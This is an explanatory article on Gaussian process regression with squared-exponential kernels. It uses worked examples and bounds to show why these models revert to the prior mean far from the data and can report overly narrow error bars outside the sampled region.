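# Squared-exponential kernels with a lengthscale for each input: why Gaussian processes extrapolate poorly and report too little uncertainty

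## What is a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, and what is a lengthscale?

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Statisticians and engineers use it to estimate a function they can measure at only a limited number of inputs, such as the ore content of the ground at each place on a map or the output of a simulation that takes hours to run. From the measurements they get an estimate at every other input, with an error bar. Geostatisticians call the method kriging, and machine-learning researchers call it Gaussian process regression. Gramacy's textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* presents it as a simple extension of linear modelling.

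Under a Gaussian process, a function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution. This is the definition in the standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006). Means and covariances completely determine a joint normal distribution, so a user has to supply only a prior mean and a kernel. The prior mean m(x) is the value the model predicts at x when no data inform the prediction. Most users set it to zero, often after subtracting the average from their measurements. The kernel k(x, x') is the covariance between the function's values at x and x', so k(x, x) is the variance of the function's value at x before any data are observed. A formula can serve as a kernel only if it gives every weighted sum of function values a variance of at least zero.

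Because measurements usually contain error, the standard model for an observation is y = f(x) + ε, where f is the unknown function and ε is independent normal noise with mean zero and variance σ_n². For a deterministic computer simulation, the natural choice is σ_n² = 0, which makes the estimate pass through every data point.

### From data to predictions

Suppose that there are n observations and that the user wants the function's value at a new input x. Under the model, the n observations and the unknown value f(x) are n + 1 jointly normal numbers, and n of them are known. The rest is a textbook operation on normal distributions: condition on the known ones. Rasmussen and Williams offer a picture of it in their chapter *Regression*. Draw functions at random from the process and throw away every one that disagrees with the data (noise-free, for the picture); the functions left over make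 up the answer. The algebra reaches the same place without the waste. The distribution of f(x) given the data is normal, with predictive mean

μ(x) = m(x) + k_n(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ (y − m)

and predictive variance

v(x) = k(x, x) − k_n(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k_n(x).

Here y lists the observations and m lists the prior mean at each training input. K is the n-by-n matrix of covariances between the training inputs, and k_n(x) lists the covariances between x and each training input. I is the identity matrix, so adding σ_n² I to K adds the noise variance σ_n² to each diagonal entry.

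The predicted mean is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the observations' departures from it, y − m. The covariances k_n(x) give more weight to observations at inputs closely related to x, and the inverse matrix gives less weight to observations that are noisy or that repeat one another. The sum can also be read as n curves added together, each with the shape of the kernel and centred on one training input, with heights that depend on the data.

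The variance v is k(x, x), the variance before any data, minus the reduction due to the observations. This reduction is never negative, so an extra observation can only shrink the variance or leave it unchanged. An error bar usually extends two standard deviations (2√v) on either side of the mean, which covers about 95% of a normal distribution. The error bar for a new noisy measurement, rather than for the function itself, uses v + σ_n² in place of v.

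For example, suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1. A single observation, y = 2, has covariance 0.607 with the function's value at x. The predictive mean at x is then 0.607 × 2/1.1 = 1.10, and the predictive variance is 1 − 0.607²/1.1 = 0.67. Adding a second observation right beside the first, with covariance 0.995 with the first and 0.546 with the function's value at x, leaves the variance at 0.67 because the two observations provide nearly the same information. If the second observation is instead on the other side of x, with covariance 0.607 with the function's value at x and only 0.135 with the first observation, the variance drops to 0.40.

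The variance formula does not include the observed values y, so if the hyperparameters (the noise variance and the constants inside the kernel) are fixed, the width of the error bars depends only on where the data lie. Neither a surprising observation nor a bad fit widens them. If the single observation had been 20 instead of 2, the mean would have moved to 11.0 and the standard deviation would have stayed at 0.82, although 20 is extremely improbable for a function whose variance is 1. An experimenter could calculate every error bar from the planned inputs before taking a measurement. In practice, users mostly fit the hyperparameters to the data, so the observed values do affect the error bars indirectly.

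### The squared-exponential kernel

The kernel carries nearly all of the model's assumptions, and the most popular choice is the squared-exponential kernel. For a single input it is

k(x, x') = σ_f² exp(−½ (x − x')²/ℓ²).

The signal variance σ_f² is the variance of the function before any data are observed, and the lengthscale ℓ sets how quickly the covariance falls as the two inputs move apart. The covariance is σ_f² at zero distance and falls to 0.607σ_f² at a distance of one lengthscale, which is where the figure in the small case came from.

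The squared-exponential kernel is also called the Gaussian kernel, the exponentiated quadratic, and the radial basis function (RBF) kernel. "Gaussian" here refers to the bell shape of the formula and is unrelated to the "Gaussian" in "Gaussian process", which can have any valid kernel. Rasmussen and Williams use "radial basis function" more broadly, for every kernel that depends on distance alone. Gramacy's chapter begins with exp(−distance²), without the half, which corresponds to a lengthscale of 1/√2, or about 0.71, in the notation above. Before comparing lengthscales from two programs, one has to check where each program puts its constants.

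With several inputs, a single ℓ would treat a difference of one degree and a difference of one metre as equal. So users give each input its own lengthscale. Writing x_j for the j-th input, the kernel becomes

k(x, x') = σ_f² exp(−½ Σ_j (x_j − x'_j)²/ℓ_j²).

*Gaussian Processes and Kernels*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, writes the kernel with a separate lengthscale ℓ_j for each input from the start. *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, a set of lecture slides by Williams, writes the same kernel using a matrix with the values 1/ℓ_j² on its diagonal, which are all equal if the inputs share a single lengthscale. Fitting all the ℓ_j to the data is called automatic relevance determination (ARD), because an input with a very long lengthscale hardly affects the covariance.

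The many lengthscales are less of a complication than they look. Define a rescaled input u_j = x_j/ℓ_j. Each term (x_j − x'_j)²/ℓ_j² is then just (u_j − u'_j)², and the kernel turns into

k = σ_f² exp(−½ r²), where r² = Σ_j (u_j − u'_j)².

This is the ordinary kernel with a single lengthscale of 1, and r is the straight-line distance between the rescaled points. Using a lengthscale for each input is therefore the same as dividing each input by its lengthscale and then using this kernel, so distance is measured in lengthscales. Suppose temperature has a lengthscale of 10 degrees and pressure has a lengthscale of 0.5 bar. Two experiments that differ by 10 degrees and 0.5 bar are √2 lengthscales apart, and their covariance is exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 times the signal variance. Recording pressure in millibars gives the same covariance if the lengthscale is changed to 500 millibars.

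Rasmussen and Williams fitted a model of this kind to a robot arm, predicting the torque at one joint from 21 inputs (the positions, velocities and accelerations of seven joints). Its 23 hyperparameters were 21 lengthscales, the signal variance and the noise variance. On 4,449 test cases, its mean squared error was 1.1% of the torque's variance, against 7.5% for linear regression. The test cases came from the same collection of 48,933 records as the training data, so the result is little guide to how well the model predicts away from its training data.

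### What a lengthscale measures

Informally, the lengthscale is roughly how far one has to move along an input before the function's value can change much. There is a more exact reading, through how often a random function from the process crosses zero. Rasmussen and Williams quote a general result for smooth processes with prior mean zero whose kernel depends only on the distance between inputs: the expected number of upward crossings of zero per unit length is

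(1/2π) √(−k''(0)/k(0)),

where k'' is the second derivative of the kernel with respect to distance. For the squared-exponential kernel k(0) = σ_f² and k''(0) = −σ_f²/ℓ². The signal variance cancels, and the answer is 1/(2πℓ). That counts only crossings from below to above. Downward crossings are equally frequent, so zeros of both kinds come at a rate of 1/(πℓ), or one every 3.1 lengthscales on average. Over an interval of length 10, a function with ℓ = 1 crosses zero about three times and a function with ℓ = 5 less than once.

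The Edinburgh notes describe the lengthscale ℓ as the typical distance between turning points, where the function switches between rising and falling. That is right to within a factor of two, since the same crossing formula, applied to the function's slope, gives an average gap of πℓ/√3, about 1.8 lengthscales. Duvenaud's *The Kernel Cookbook*, an online guide to choosing kernels, gives a practical rule that one generally cannot extrapolate more than ℓ units beyond the data.

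A wrong lengthscale also changes how the model splits the data into signal and noise. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a process with ℓ = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then made predictions with the wrong ℓ, refitting the signal and noise variances each time. With ℓ = 0.3, the fitted noise standard deviation dropped to 0.00005. A difference between two neighbouring observations that was noise under the correct model now required a sharp wiggle in the function, and the error bars grew rapidly away from each data point. With ℓ = 3, the fitted noise standard deviation rose to 0.89, and the model fitted a slowly varying function with a lot of noise.

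### The Matérn alternative

Functions from a squared-exponential process can be differentiated any number of times. The usual alternative is the Matérn family, in which a parameter ν, the order, controls the smoothness: functions of order ν have k derivatives only if ν is larger than k. As ν grows without limit, the Matérn kernel turns into the squared-exponential. Order 3/2 gives functions with one derivative, and its formula is short:

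k = σ_f² (1 + √3 r) exp(−√3 r),

with r again the distance in lengthscales. Plotted against distance the two kernels look much alike, as their values relative to σ_f² show.

| Distance in lengthscales | Squared-exponential | Matérn, order 3/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The two kernels behave differently at very short distances. For small r, the squared-exponential is approximately 1 − r²/2, while the Matérn kernel of order 3/2 is approximately 1 − 3r²/2 + √3 r³. Because r is a distance and cannot be negative, the third derivative of the cubic term with respect to the input jumps at r = 0, so functions drawn from the Matérn process have no second derivative.

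Rasmussen and Williams thought the squared-exponential was probably the most widely used kernel in its field. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (Karvonen and Oates, 2026) lists the standard Python library scikit-learn among the packages that still use the squared-exponential by default. The statistician Michael Stein argued in 1999 that the kernel's smoothness is unrealistic for many physical processes, and recommended the Matérn family instead.

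### Extrapolation and overconfidence

Extrapolation is prediction at an input outside the region that the training inputs cover. A large hole in the middle of the sample also counts as uncovered. With one input, extrapolation mostly means predicting beyond the smallest or largest training value. With several inputs, a point can be within the range of each input and still be far from all the training data. Suppose the training inputs are the eleven points (0, 0), (1, 1), and so on up to (10, 10). The point (1, 9) is within both ranges, but no training input combines a low first value with a high second one. The closest training input is (5, 5). If both lengthscales are 2, it is 2.8 lengthscales away, and the covariance is under 2% of the signal variance. A prediction at (1, 9) is therefore an extrapolation, but checking each input's minimum and maximum would not reveal this. The more inputs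 there are, the more room there is for such combinations.

Whether a point requires extrapolation in this sense depends on where the data lie, not on the model's lengthscales. If the lengthscales are wrong, a point far from all the data can still be close when distance is measured in lengthscales.

A model is overconfident when its predictive standard deviation is much smaller than its actual error. Karvonen and Oates define the term this way and set no threshold for "much". Even if the model is right, the true value lies more than two standard deviations from the mean at about one point in twenty, but an error of twenty standard deviations indicates overconfidence. Error bars alone can't reveal overconfidence, because the definition depends on the true function. Detecting it requires measurements that the model has not seen, made in the region where the predictions will be used.

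## What does the model predict near its data, at their edge and far beyond?

Once the hyperparameters are fixed, the formulas for the predictive mean and variance settle what the model does at every input. The smallest case shows most of the behaviour: one noise-free observation y, a prior mean of 0 and a signal variance of 1. At a query point r lengthscales from the observation, the formulas shrink to

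μ = y exp(−r²/2) and v = 1 − exp(−r²).

| Distance in lengthscales | Weight on y | Standard deviation | Two-standard-deviation band if y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 1.79 to 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.82 to 2.71 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 | −0.38 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.99 | −1.71 to 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.98 to 2.02 |

If the prior mean is another number m, the prediction is a weighted average of the observation y and the prior mean, μ = wy + (1 − w)m, with w = exp(−r²/2). The weight column gives the observation's share of the prediction, and the rest is the prior mean's share. That share is 0.5% at a tenth of a lengthscale from the observation and 99% at three lengthscales, where the band is almost the same as before any measurement.

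### Close to the data

According to Rasmussen and Williams, a basic assumption of learning from examples is that inputs close together are likely to have similar outputs. The squared-exponential kernel expresses this similarity as a number, which is very near 1 at distances much shorter than a lengthscale, so a bad prior mean does little harm there. If the prior mean m is wrong by 10 units, that error shifts the prediction by about 0.05 units at a tenth of a lengthscale from the data and by 3.9 units at one lengthscale.

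For small r, the value in the standard deviation column is roughly r itself. One observation fixes the function's height at one input but leaves its slope open, and under this kernel the slope at any input has standard deviation σ_f/ℓ. A step of a tenth of a lengthscale can therefore change the function by about a tenth of σ_f. A second observation close by removes most of this uncertainty, because two heights give a slope and a smooth function's slope changes little between nearby points. Midway between two observations half a lengthscale apart, the standard deviation is 0.04σ_f, compared with 0.25σ_f if there were only one of them.

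Noise reduces the weight of each observation, but repeated observations restore most of it. With a noise variance of 0.1, a single observation gets a weight of 1/1.1 = 0.91 at its own input, and the prior mean gets the remaining 9%. Ten observations at the same input are equivalent to one observation with a tenth of the noise variance, so their joint weight is 1/1.01 = 0.99.

*Gaussian Process Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, fits a Gaussian process to 50 noisy measurements of sin(x) + ½ sin(4x), evenly spaced between x = 0 and x = 5. The noise standard deviation is 0.25. Fitting gave a lengthscale of 0.30 and a noise standard deviation of 0.24. The predictive mean nearly coincides with the true curve, and the 95% band contains the whole curve without looking too wide.

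That example meets three conditions: the function is smooth, the lengthscale suits it, and the inputs are dense. The inputs lie 0.1 apart, a third of a lengthscale, so about six measurements fall within one lengthscale of any interior point. The previous section showed how a poor lengthscale affects the split between signal and noise. Sparse inputs cause a different problem, which affects predictions within the sample as well as outside it. Suppose two neighbouring noise-free observations both equal 1, the prior mean is 0, and no other data lie nearby. Midway between them the predictive mean is 1.07 if the gap is two lengthscales wide, 0.64 if it is three, 0.27 if it is four and 0.02 if it is six. In the three wider gaps the curve falls towards the prior mean, although nothing in the data suggests a dip.

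Where the inputs are dense enough, the predictive variance can be a good guide to the actual error. Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, trained Gaussian processes on physical systems on one side of a phase transition, such as a magnet above its critical temperature, and tested them on the other side. Inside the training region, the predictive variance nearly matched the squared error, and almost every point fell within two standard deviations of the prediction. Across the transition, the variance was well below the error. A search procedure built the kernels from sums and products of simpler ones, so the result supports the general point about dense data but does not test the squared-exponential kernel specifically.

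### At the edge

One observation can't show what happens to a trend, but two can. Let f(0) = 0 and f(0.5) = 0.5, both without noise, with a prior mean of 0 and with σ_f = ℓ = 1. Solving the two equations for the weights gives

μ(x) = 2.26 exp(−(x − 0.5)²/2) − 1.99 exp(−x²/2).

This is a tall bell centred on the second observation minus a slightly shorter bell centred on the first.

| x | Predictive mean | Standard deviation | Straight line through the data |
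|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 1.15 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 1.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4 |

Past the last observation, the mean keeps rising to a peak of about 0.80 near x = 1.15, roughly two thirds of a lengthscale beyond the data. It then falls back to zero, even though no observation is lower than the one before it.

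The two bells show how this comes about. Just to the right of the data, the negative bell is already on its steep flank and fades quickly, while the positive bell is still near its flat top, so the difference grows. Further out, both bells fade and nothing remains. A second way of writing the same prediction is perhaps more useful. If the data fix the function's height a (measured from the prior mean) and its slope b at some input, and nothing else, then the predictive mean at a distance d from that input is the prior mean plus

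(a + bd) exp(−d²/2ℓ²).

The first factor is the straight line through the data, and the second is the kernel's decay, which eventually flattens that line. The two observations above nearly fix the height and slope at their midpoint, at a = 0.25 and b = 1. The formula then gives a peak at x = 1.13, close to the exact answer. The peak is about one lengthscale out when a is small compared with bℓ, and closer when the function is far from its prior mean at the edge.

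So the model extrapolates a trend for roughly one lengthscale, which agrees with Duvenaud's rule of thumb. More observations near the edge add terms inside the bracket. If the data also determine the curvature, the bracket gains a term in d², and so on for higher derivatives. With these extra terms, the prediction follows the trend for longer before it turns.

The error bars in this example are adequate at first. At x = 1.15, the line is 0.35 above the mean, less than one standard deviation. It is 2.3 standard deviations away at x = 2.5 and 4 standard deviations away at x = 4, as the band stops widening while the line keeps rising.

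### Far beyond

The general case needs only one fact about the kernel, that it goes to zero as the distance grows. The predictive mean is the prior mean m(x) plus k_n(x)ᵀ α, where the vector α = (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ (y − m) depends on the data and the hyperparameters but not on x. All of the dependence on x, apart from the prior mean itself, is in k_n(x). Let r be the distance in lengthscales from x to the nearest training input. No entry of k_n(x) can exceed σ_f² exp(−r²/2), so

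|μ(x) − m(x)| ≤ σ_f² exp(−r²/2) Σ_i |α_i|.

As r grows, the right-hand side goes to zero and the predictive mean returns to the prior mean. Statisticians call this mean reversion. The data reduce the variance by k_n(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k_n(x). This term contains k_n(x) twice, so it shrinks like exp(−r²), and v(x) levels off at σ_f². Because of the doubled exponent, the standard deviation usually gets close to its limit before the mean gets close to the prior mean. In the one-observation table, the standard deviation has reached 99% of its limit two lengthscales from the observation, while the observation still has a weight of 14% in the mean.

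The kernel falls to 0.03% of its maximum at four lengthscales and to about four parts in a million at five. But how soon the prediction returns to the prior mean also depends on the sum of the |α_i|, which can be large. In the two-observation example, the weights were 2.26 and −1.99 for data no larger than 0.5. Many precise observations close together produce larger weights of alternating sign, which can delay the return and keep the error bars narrow for some distance outside the data, as the next section explains.

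Beyond that zone the prediction no longer depends on the data, except through any hyperparameters the user fitted to them. It is m(x) ± 2σ_f whether x is ten lengthscales from the data or ten thousand. *Regression* points out that in a linear model with uncertain coefficients, by contrast, the predictive uncertainty grows with the size of the input, because a small error in the slope becomes a large error far away. In a squared-exponential process, the signal variance limits the uncertainty at every distance from the data.

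### A trend that the model has no way to continue

Suppose the true function is f(x) = x and the user measures it without noise at the whole numbers from 0 to 10. The prior mean is 5, the average of the measurements. The signal standard deviation σ_f is 3, close to the measurements' standard deviation of about 3.2, and the lengthscale is 3. These values are hand-picked, but a user who looked only at the spread of the data might well choose them.

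At x = 30 the nearest observation is 20 units away, or 6.7 lengthscales, and the kernel has dropped to about two ten-billionths of its maximum. The predictive mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3, so a 95% band (1.96 standard deviations on each side) runs from −0.9 to 10.9. The true value is 30, which is 8.3 standard deviations from the mean. If the model were right, an error that large would occur about once in 10¹⁶ tries. At x = 100 the error is 31.7 standard deviations, because the true value has risen to 100 while the predictive mean and standard deviation have stayed the same.

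The model fits all eleven observations exactly, and nothing in the fit would warn the user.

Fitting the hyperparameters usually makes this failure less severe. The slope of a random function from the process has standard deviation σ_f/ℓ, and its turning points lie about 1.8ℓ apart. Data that climb steadily with a slope of 1 and don't turn in ten units are most probable under a process whose slopes are typically about 1 and whose turning points are much more than 10 apart. The wide spacing requires a large ℓ, and σ_f must then also be large to keep the typical slope near 1. Suppose the fit stops at ℓ = 30 and σ_f = 30, and the data fix only the height and slope at x = 5. The formula from the edge of the data then gives a mean of 22.7 at x = 30, with a standard deviation of 11.8, and the truth is comfortably inside the band.

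*Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (2022) shows that as the lengthscale goes to infinity, Gaussian process regression becomes polynomial regression or a type of spline regression, depending on the kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel without noise, the limit is ordinary polynomial interpolation, so if the data lie on a straight line, the predictions continue along it. A very long lengthscale thus makes the model behave more like a trend line over any fixed range.

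But this only moves the failure further out. With ℓ = 30 and σ_f = 30, the mean is back at 5 by x = 200, and the truth is 6.5 standard deviations away. The fit may also never find the long lengthscale. In 2022 a newcomer to GPyTorch, a Python library for Gaussian processes, trained a model on the line 1000 − x at the whole numbers from 0 to 99, with almost no noise, and asked for predictions up to x = 999. The mean returned to about 900 and stayed there, while the true line falls to 1. Lightrun's *Unexpected extropolation behavior of a simple example* reposts the exchange, in which the user calls this very strange and notes that MATLAB gave a reasonable prediction from the same data. One reply suspected that the optimiser had got stuck at a poor local optimum with a tiny lengthscale, and advised several restarts. Another said the result was not strange, because this kernel reverts to its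 mean, which here was a constant that the program had learned. Both replies may be right, since a long lengthscale would have carried the line further, but the model would still have returned to its constant eventually.

The model can't use a long lengthscale to continue a trend beyond the data if the data also wiggle around that trend. A physics thesis, *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021), fits a squared-exponential model to a straight line plus a cosine, measured with noise at fifteen random inputs between −1 and 1. The lengthscale has to be short to follow the cosine, which makes it too short to continue the line, so outside the interval the predictions return to zero, the prior mean. The thesis concludes that robust extrapolation would need a non-zero mean function or a kernel whose covariance does not decay with distance. A later section compares such remedies.

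### Is the return to the prior mean a fault?

One defence of the prediction at x = 30 is that it follows from probability theory, given the user's prior and the data. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that far from the data the model returns the prior, so the band there is the one the prior implied before any measurements. On this view, the band is overconfident only if the prior variance or the fitted lengthscale is misleading, for instance when the user has tuned σ_f to a training set that does not represent the function's scale elsewhere. The linear-trend example is such a case, since a σ_f of 3 describes the line only between 0 and 10.

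These extrapolations also have a practical defence. Gramacy writes in the chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* that nobody should trust them far outside the data, but that they are at least predictable, unlike those of a polynomial regression. A fifth-degree polynomial can reach enormous values just past the last observation, whereas a Gaussian process returns to a level the user knows in advance, with a band of known width.

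Some researchers build this behaviour in deliberately. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) concerns decision trees, which split the inputs into regions and fit a simple model in each. Ordinary trees extend a constant or a straight line beyond the data, and their stated uncertainty does not grow. The paper puts a Gaussian process in each region and uses it for predictions outside the data, so that the mean gradually returns to the prior mean and the variance rises to the prior variance. It calls this controlled extrapolation.

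The conditioning is correct, but it starts from a prior that few users chose as a belief about distant points. Most kept the default mean and let the program fit σ_f to their data. Almost nobody who had just seen eleven points on a perfect line would predict that the function at x = 30 is about 5, give or take 6.

Ambrogioni (2023) argues in *Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes* that mean reversion is a flaw in the standard kernels, because with no other information the best guess for a later value is the present one. If a girl had very high grades in primary school, it is safer to expect good grades at college than to expect the population average. Many other methods follow this principle. Nearest-neighbour regression, for example, uses the closest training point however far away it is.

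Switching from the squared-exponential kernel to a Matérn one would not stop the predictive mean from returning to the prior mean far from the data. Ambrogioni shows that this happens with every kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs and whose absolute value has a finite integral. With one observation, the predictive mean is the prior mean plus k(r)/k(0) times the observation's difference from the prior mean, and this ratio goes to zero as r grows because the integral is finite.

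To measure how reversion to the mean affects forecasts, Ambrogioni took the share prices of 40 S&P 500 companies, on a logarithmic scale and smoothed with a 35-day moving average. Each model used 100 days of prices to forecast the next 300. The score was the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual prices, so lower is better. The squared-exponential kernel scored 76.0 and the Matérn kernel of order 3/2 scored 74.8. A modified squared-exponential kernel, which gives the prior infinite variance and so has no level to return to, scored 3.9. Ambrogioni chose share prices because people do not expect them to revert to a mean, so the test shows how much reversion worsens forecasts where it is the wrong assumption, but not how often it is wrong.

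A second experiment in the same work is less one-sided. It used public regression datasets with six inputs and only 100 training points each, and Ambrogioni says it is unclear whether mean reversion suits them. The kernels without reversion did better on four of the five datasets listed in the main comparison. On one of those four, about building energy use, the modified kernel scored 2.5 and the squared-exponential 37.6 (lower is better). On the fifth, about bicycle hire, the squared-exponential scored 3.5 and the modified kernel 12.0. With so few points spread over six inputs, most test points probably sat in gaps, so the sagging between observations seen in the two-neighbour example probably explains why kernels with reversion did worse on the four datasets. All of these kernels used a single lengthscale for all inputs, and kernels with one per input might rank differently.

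The principle that the present value is the best guess is an assumption about the function, and it doesn't suit every function. One of Ambrogioni's test functions is close to 1 inside a disc and close to −1 everywhere outside it. Far from the data, a zero-mean squared-exponential process returns to 0, so it is wrong at every distant point. Gramacy's chapter uses x₁ exp(−x₁² − x₂²), which has a hill and a valley near the origin and is flat at zero beyond them, so the same model with the same prior is right at every distant point. Many real quantities resemble Gramacy's function, such as the error left after a good physical formula has removed the trend. For these, a return to zero is a sensible forecast, and a model that kept predicting the last value would do worse.

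The two sides disagree less than it seems. Both accept the formulas, and the economics text, like the critics, attributes the problem to a σ_f that describes the sample but not the world outside it. The remaining question is whether, in each application, the user would accept m(x) ± 2σ_f as the range for a point nobody has measured. In the line example, the user clearly would not.

However, this defence covers only points far enough from the data for the band to have reached its full width. Karvonen and Oates complain that the conditional variance is much too small at nearer points, where the predictions have not yet returned to the prior.

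## Why can the error bars stay narrow outside the region that was sampled?

The band around a squared-exponential prediction can stay narrow a long way from the data before it reaches its full width. Karvonen and Oates show this with noise-free measurements of a function of two inputs, taken on a grid where both inputs run from 1 to 2. They set the lengthscale to 2 and plot the predictive variance over the larger square where both inputs run from −2 to 2. With Matérn kernels of order 1/2 and 3/2, the variance rises quickly outside the sampled square. With the squared-exponential kernel, it is essentially zero over the whole square from 0 to 1, which contains no data, and well below the Matérn values elsewhere.

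An example with one input shows how misleading narrow error bars can be. Take ten noise-free measurements, evenly spaced from x = 1 to x = 2, with a lengthscale of 2, a signal variance of 1 and a prior mean of 0. At x = −2, one and a half lengthscales beyond the nearest measurement, the squared-exponential kernel gives a standard deviation of 0.03, and the Matérn kernel of order 1/2 gives 0.97. Suppose the true function is zero for every x above 0 and equals −x below 0, as a building's heating demand might behave around a threshold temperature. All ten measurements are 0, so both kernels predict 0 at x = −2. The true value is 2, which is about two standard deviations from the Matérn prediction and 58 from the squared-exponential one.

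### Functions that one small piece determines

Karvonen and Oates attribute the narrow band to the kernel being analytic. A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals its Taylor series, the infinite polynomial built from its derivatives at that point. For functions drawn from a squared-exponential process, the series converges on the whole line, so a function's value and all its derivatives at one point determine it everywhere. Its values on any short interval determine those derivatives, and therefore the rest of the function.

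The heating function is not analytic. At x = 1.5 its height and all its derivatives are zero, so its Taylor series there is zero everywhere and does not match the function's rise below x = 0. Even a function with infinitely many derivatives can fail to be analytic. The standard example is the bump function, which equals exp(−1/(1 − x²)) between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere. All its derivatives are zero at −1 and 1, where it meets the flat parts.

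The kernel's own series expansion, which Karvonen and Oates give, makes the point concrete. With u = x/ℓ, it implies that every random function from the process has the form

f(x) = σ_f exp(−u²/2) (ξ₀ + ξ₁u + ξ₂u²/√2! + ξ₃u³/√3! + …),

where the ξ's are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The same list of numbers serves the entire line, and no stretch of it has randomness of its own. Measuring f(0) reveals ξ₀, the slope at 0 then reveals ξ₁, and each further derivative reveals one more.

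Karvonen, Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *A Probabilistic Taylor Expansion with Applications in Filtering and Differential Equations*, note a general rule for data of this type: the variance that remains is the sum of the squared terms that the data have not revealed. For the squared-exponential kernel, after N noise-free readings at one point (the height and the first N − 1 derivatives), the variance at a distance of r lengthscales is therefore

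v = σ_f² exp(−r²) Σ_{p ≥ N} r²ᵖ/p!.

With N = 1 this is σ_f²(1 − exp(−r²)), the single-observation formula from the previous section. The sum is also the probability that a Poisson count with mean r² is N or more. N ordinary measurements close together have nearly the same effect as N derivative readings, so the formula is a good approximation to the variance for a tight cluster of data. The table gives standard deviations in units of σ_f.

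| Readings | 1 lengthscale away | 2 away | 3 away | 5 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 20 | under 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| 40 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | 0.06 |

This explains how the band can be narrow outside the data and still return to full width. Along any row, the query point moves away from a fixed set of data, and the standard deviation rises to σ_f. Going down a column adds data elsewhere while the query point stays fixed, and the standard deviation falls to zero. The band changes from narrow to wide around r² ≈ N, so N readings keep it narrow out to somewhat less than √N lengthscales, and doubling that distance takes four times as many readings.

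### A bound for points anywhere in an interval

Real measurements are not derivatives at a single point. Karvonen and Oates prove a bound that holds however the inputs are placed. If n distinct inputs lie anywhere in an interval from a to b, the measurements have no noise and σ_f is 1, then at every x in the interval

v(x) ≤ 2 (√2 (b − a)/ℓ)²ⁿ / n!.

For an interval one lengthscale long, the bound is 2 × 2ⁿ/n!, so ten points bring it below 0.0006, even if all ten lie in the leftmost hundredth of the interval. For an interval two lengthscales long, 20 points give a bound of 0.95, which is almost uninformative because the variance can't exceed 1. With 30 points, the bound is about 0.00001. In general, the bound starts to become informative once n passes about 5.4 times the square of the interval's length in lengthscales, which is about 540 points for an interval of ten lengthscales.

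The proof replaces the Gaussian process by something simpler and worse. The predictive variance at x equals a squared worst-case error: the largest error that the best weighted sum of the observations can make on any function of size at most 1. Size here is the norm of the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions that the kernel defines. Since the Gaussian process already uses the best weights, any other weighted sum gives an upper bound. Karvonen and Oates use the polynomial of degree n − 1 that passes through the n observations. By a textbook result, its error at x is the n-th derivative of the function at some point in the interval, divided by n!, times the product of the distances from x to the inputs. Each distance is at most b − a. The n-th derivative of a function of size 1 is at most

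ℓ⁻ⁿ √((2n)!/(2ⁿ n!)).

For ten points in an interval one lengthscale long, the limit on the tenth derivative is 25,588 in units of ℓ⁻¹⁰. Dividing by 10!, which is 3,628,800, shows that the error is at most 0.007, and squaring that shows that the variance is at most 0.00005. The published bound of 0.0006 is looser because its derivation rounds up to get a simpler formula. The limit on the nth derivative grows far more slowly than n!, so the error bound goes to zero as points are added, whatever the length of the interval.

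The model also behaves much like a polynomial with such data. *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* proves a polynomial limit for long lengthscales that covers both the predictive mean and the predictive variance. Ten noise-free points within half a lengthscale give roughly a ninth-degree polynomial multiplied by a wide bell curve. Few people would trust a ninth-degree polynomial far outside its data, yet in the heating example the error bar at x = −2 is only 0.07 on either side.

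### Several inputs, and the arrangements that escape

With d inputs, Karvonen and Oates assume that the data include a full grid with m values of each input. The bound becomes 2d (√2 (b − a)/ℓ)²ᵐ/m!, where every input runs from a to b. In their picture the domain is two lengthscales wide, so the bound becomes useful only at about 30 values per input, or 900 points for two inputs. The actual variance becomes small with far fewer points. On a grid the squared-exponential kernel factorises, so 1 − v is the product of the values of 1 − v calculated for each input separately. A ten-by-ten grid in the sampled square leaves a variance of about 0.002 at the opposite corner, (−2, −2).

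The variance goes to zero at every point of the input space if the inputs eventually fill some open region densely, however small, whether or not they lie on a grid. This theorem does not establish how fast the variance shrinks when there is more than one input.

For some arrangements of inputs, the error bars can't shrink to zero outside the sampled region. If all the inputs lie on a curve defined by a polynomial equation, such as a straight line or a circle in the plane, the variance at each point off the curve stays above some positive level, however many measurements the user adds on the curve. This happens because the kernel's function space contains that polynomial multiplied by a Gaussian. This product is zero at every measurement and non-zero off the curve, so the data can't rule it out.

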